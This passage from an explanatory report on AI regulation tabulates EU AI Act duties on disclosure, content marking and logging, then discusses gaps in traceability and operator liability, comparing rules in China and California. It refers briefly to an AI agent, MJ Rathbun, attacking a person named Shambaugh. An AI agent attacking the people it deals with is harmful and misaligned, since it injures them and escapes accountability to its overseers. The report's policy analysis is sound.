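| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for certain systems already on the market | No |
| Build high-risk systems to record events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Not by itself |
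| Keep those logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer, for logs under their control | The same dates | Not by itself |
| Put the provider's name and contact details on a high-risk system | Provider | The same dates | No |

Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that the postponement leaves the transparency duties in force. Those duties would have done little for Shambaugh, who already knew he was dealing with an AI. MJ Rathbun's operator might not count as a deployer, because the 2024 text exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities.

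Buying plywood and writing code for a charting library are not on the high-risk list either, so the logging duties normally wouldn't apply to the studio's agent even after 2027. Where the duties do apply, logs kept for six months would still exist when a victim discovers a fraud after six weeks, but could be gone by the time a claim reaches court two years later. The 2024 text also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. Technical standards might eventually add such details, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to support the Act, and it covers quality management.

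Rules elsewhere also tend to identify the wrong party for this purpose. Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated files to carry hidden labels with the name or code of the service provider, which may be neither the operator nor the principal. China's agent-identity system would lead to the principal, but it is still voluntary. Since 2019, California has required some bots to disclose that they are bots, but not who runs them. After the attack, Shambaugh called for rules on operators' liability and on tracing who owns an agent, which platforms would have to enforce. Under the European rules now in force, GitHub could still accept code from an agent without knowing who is responsible for it.
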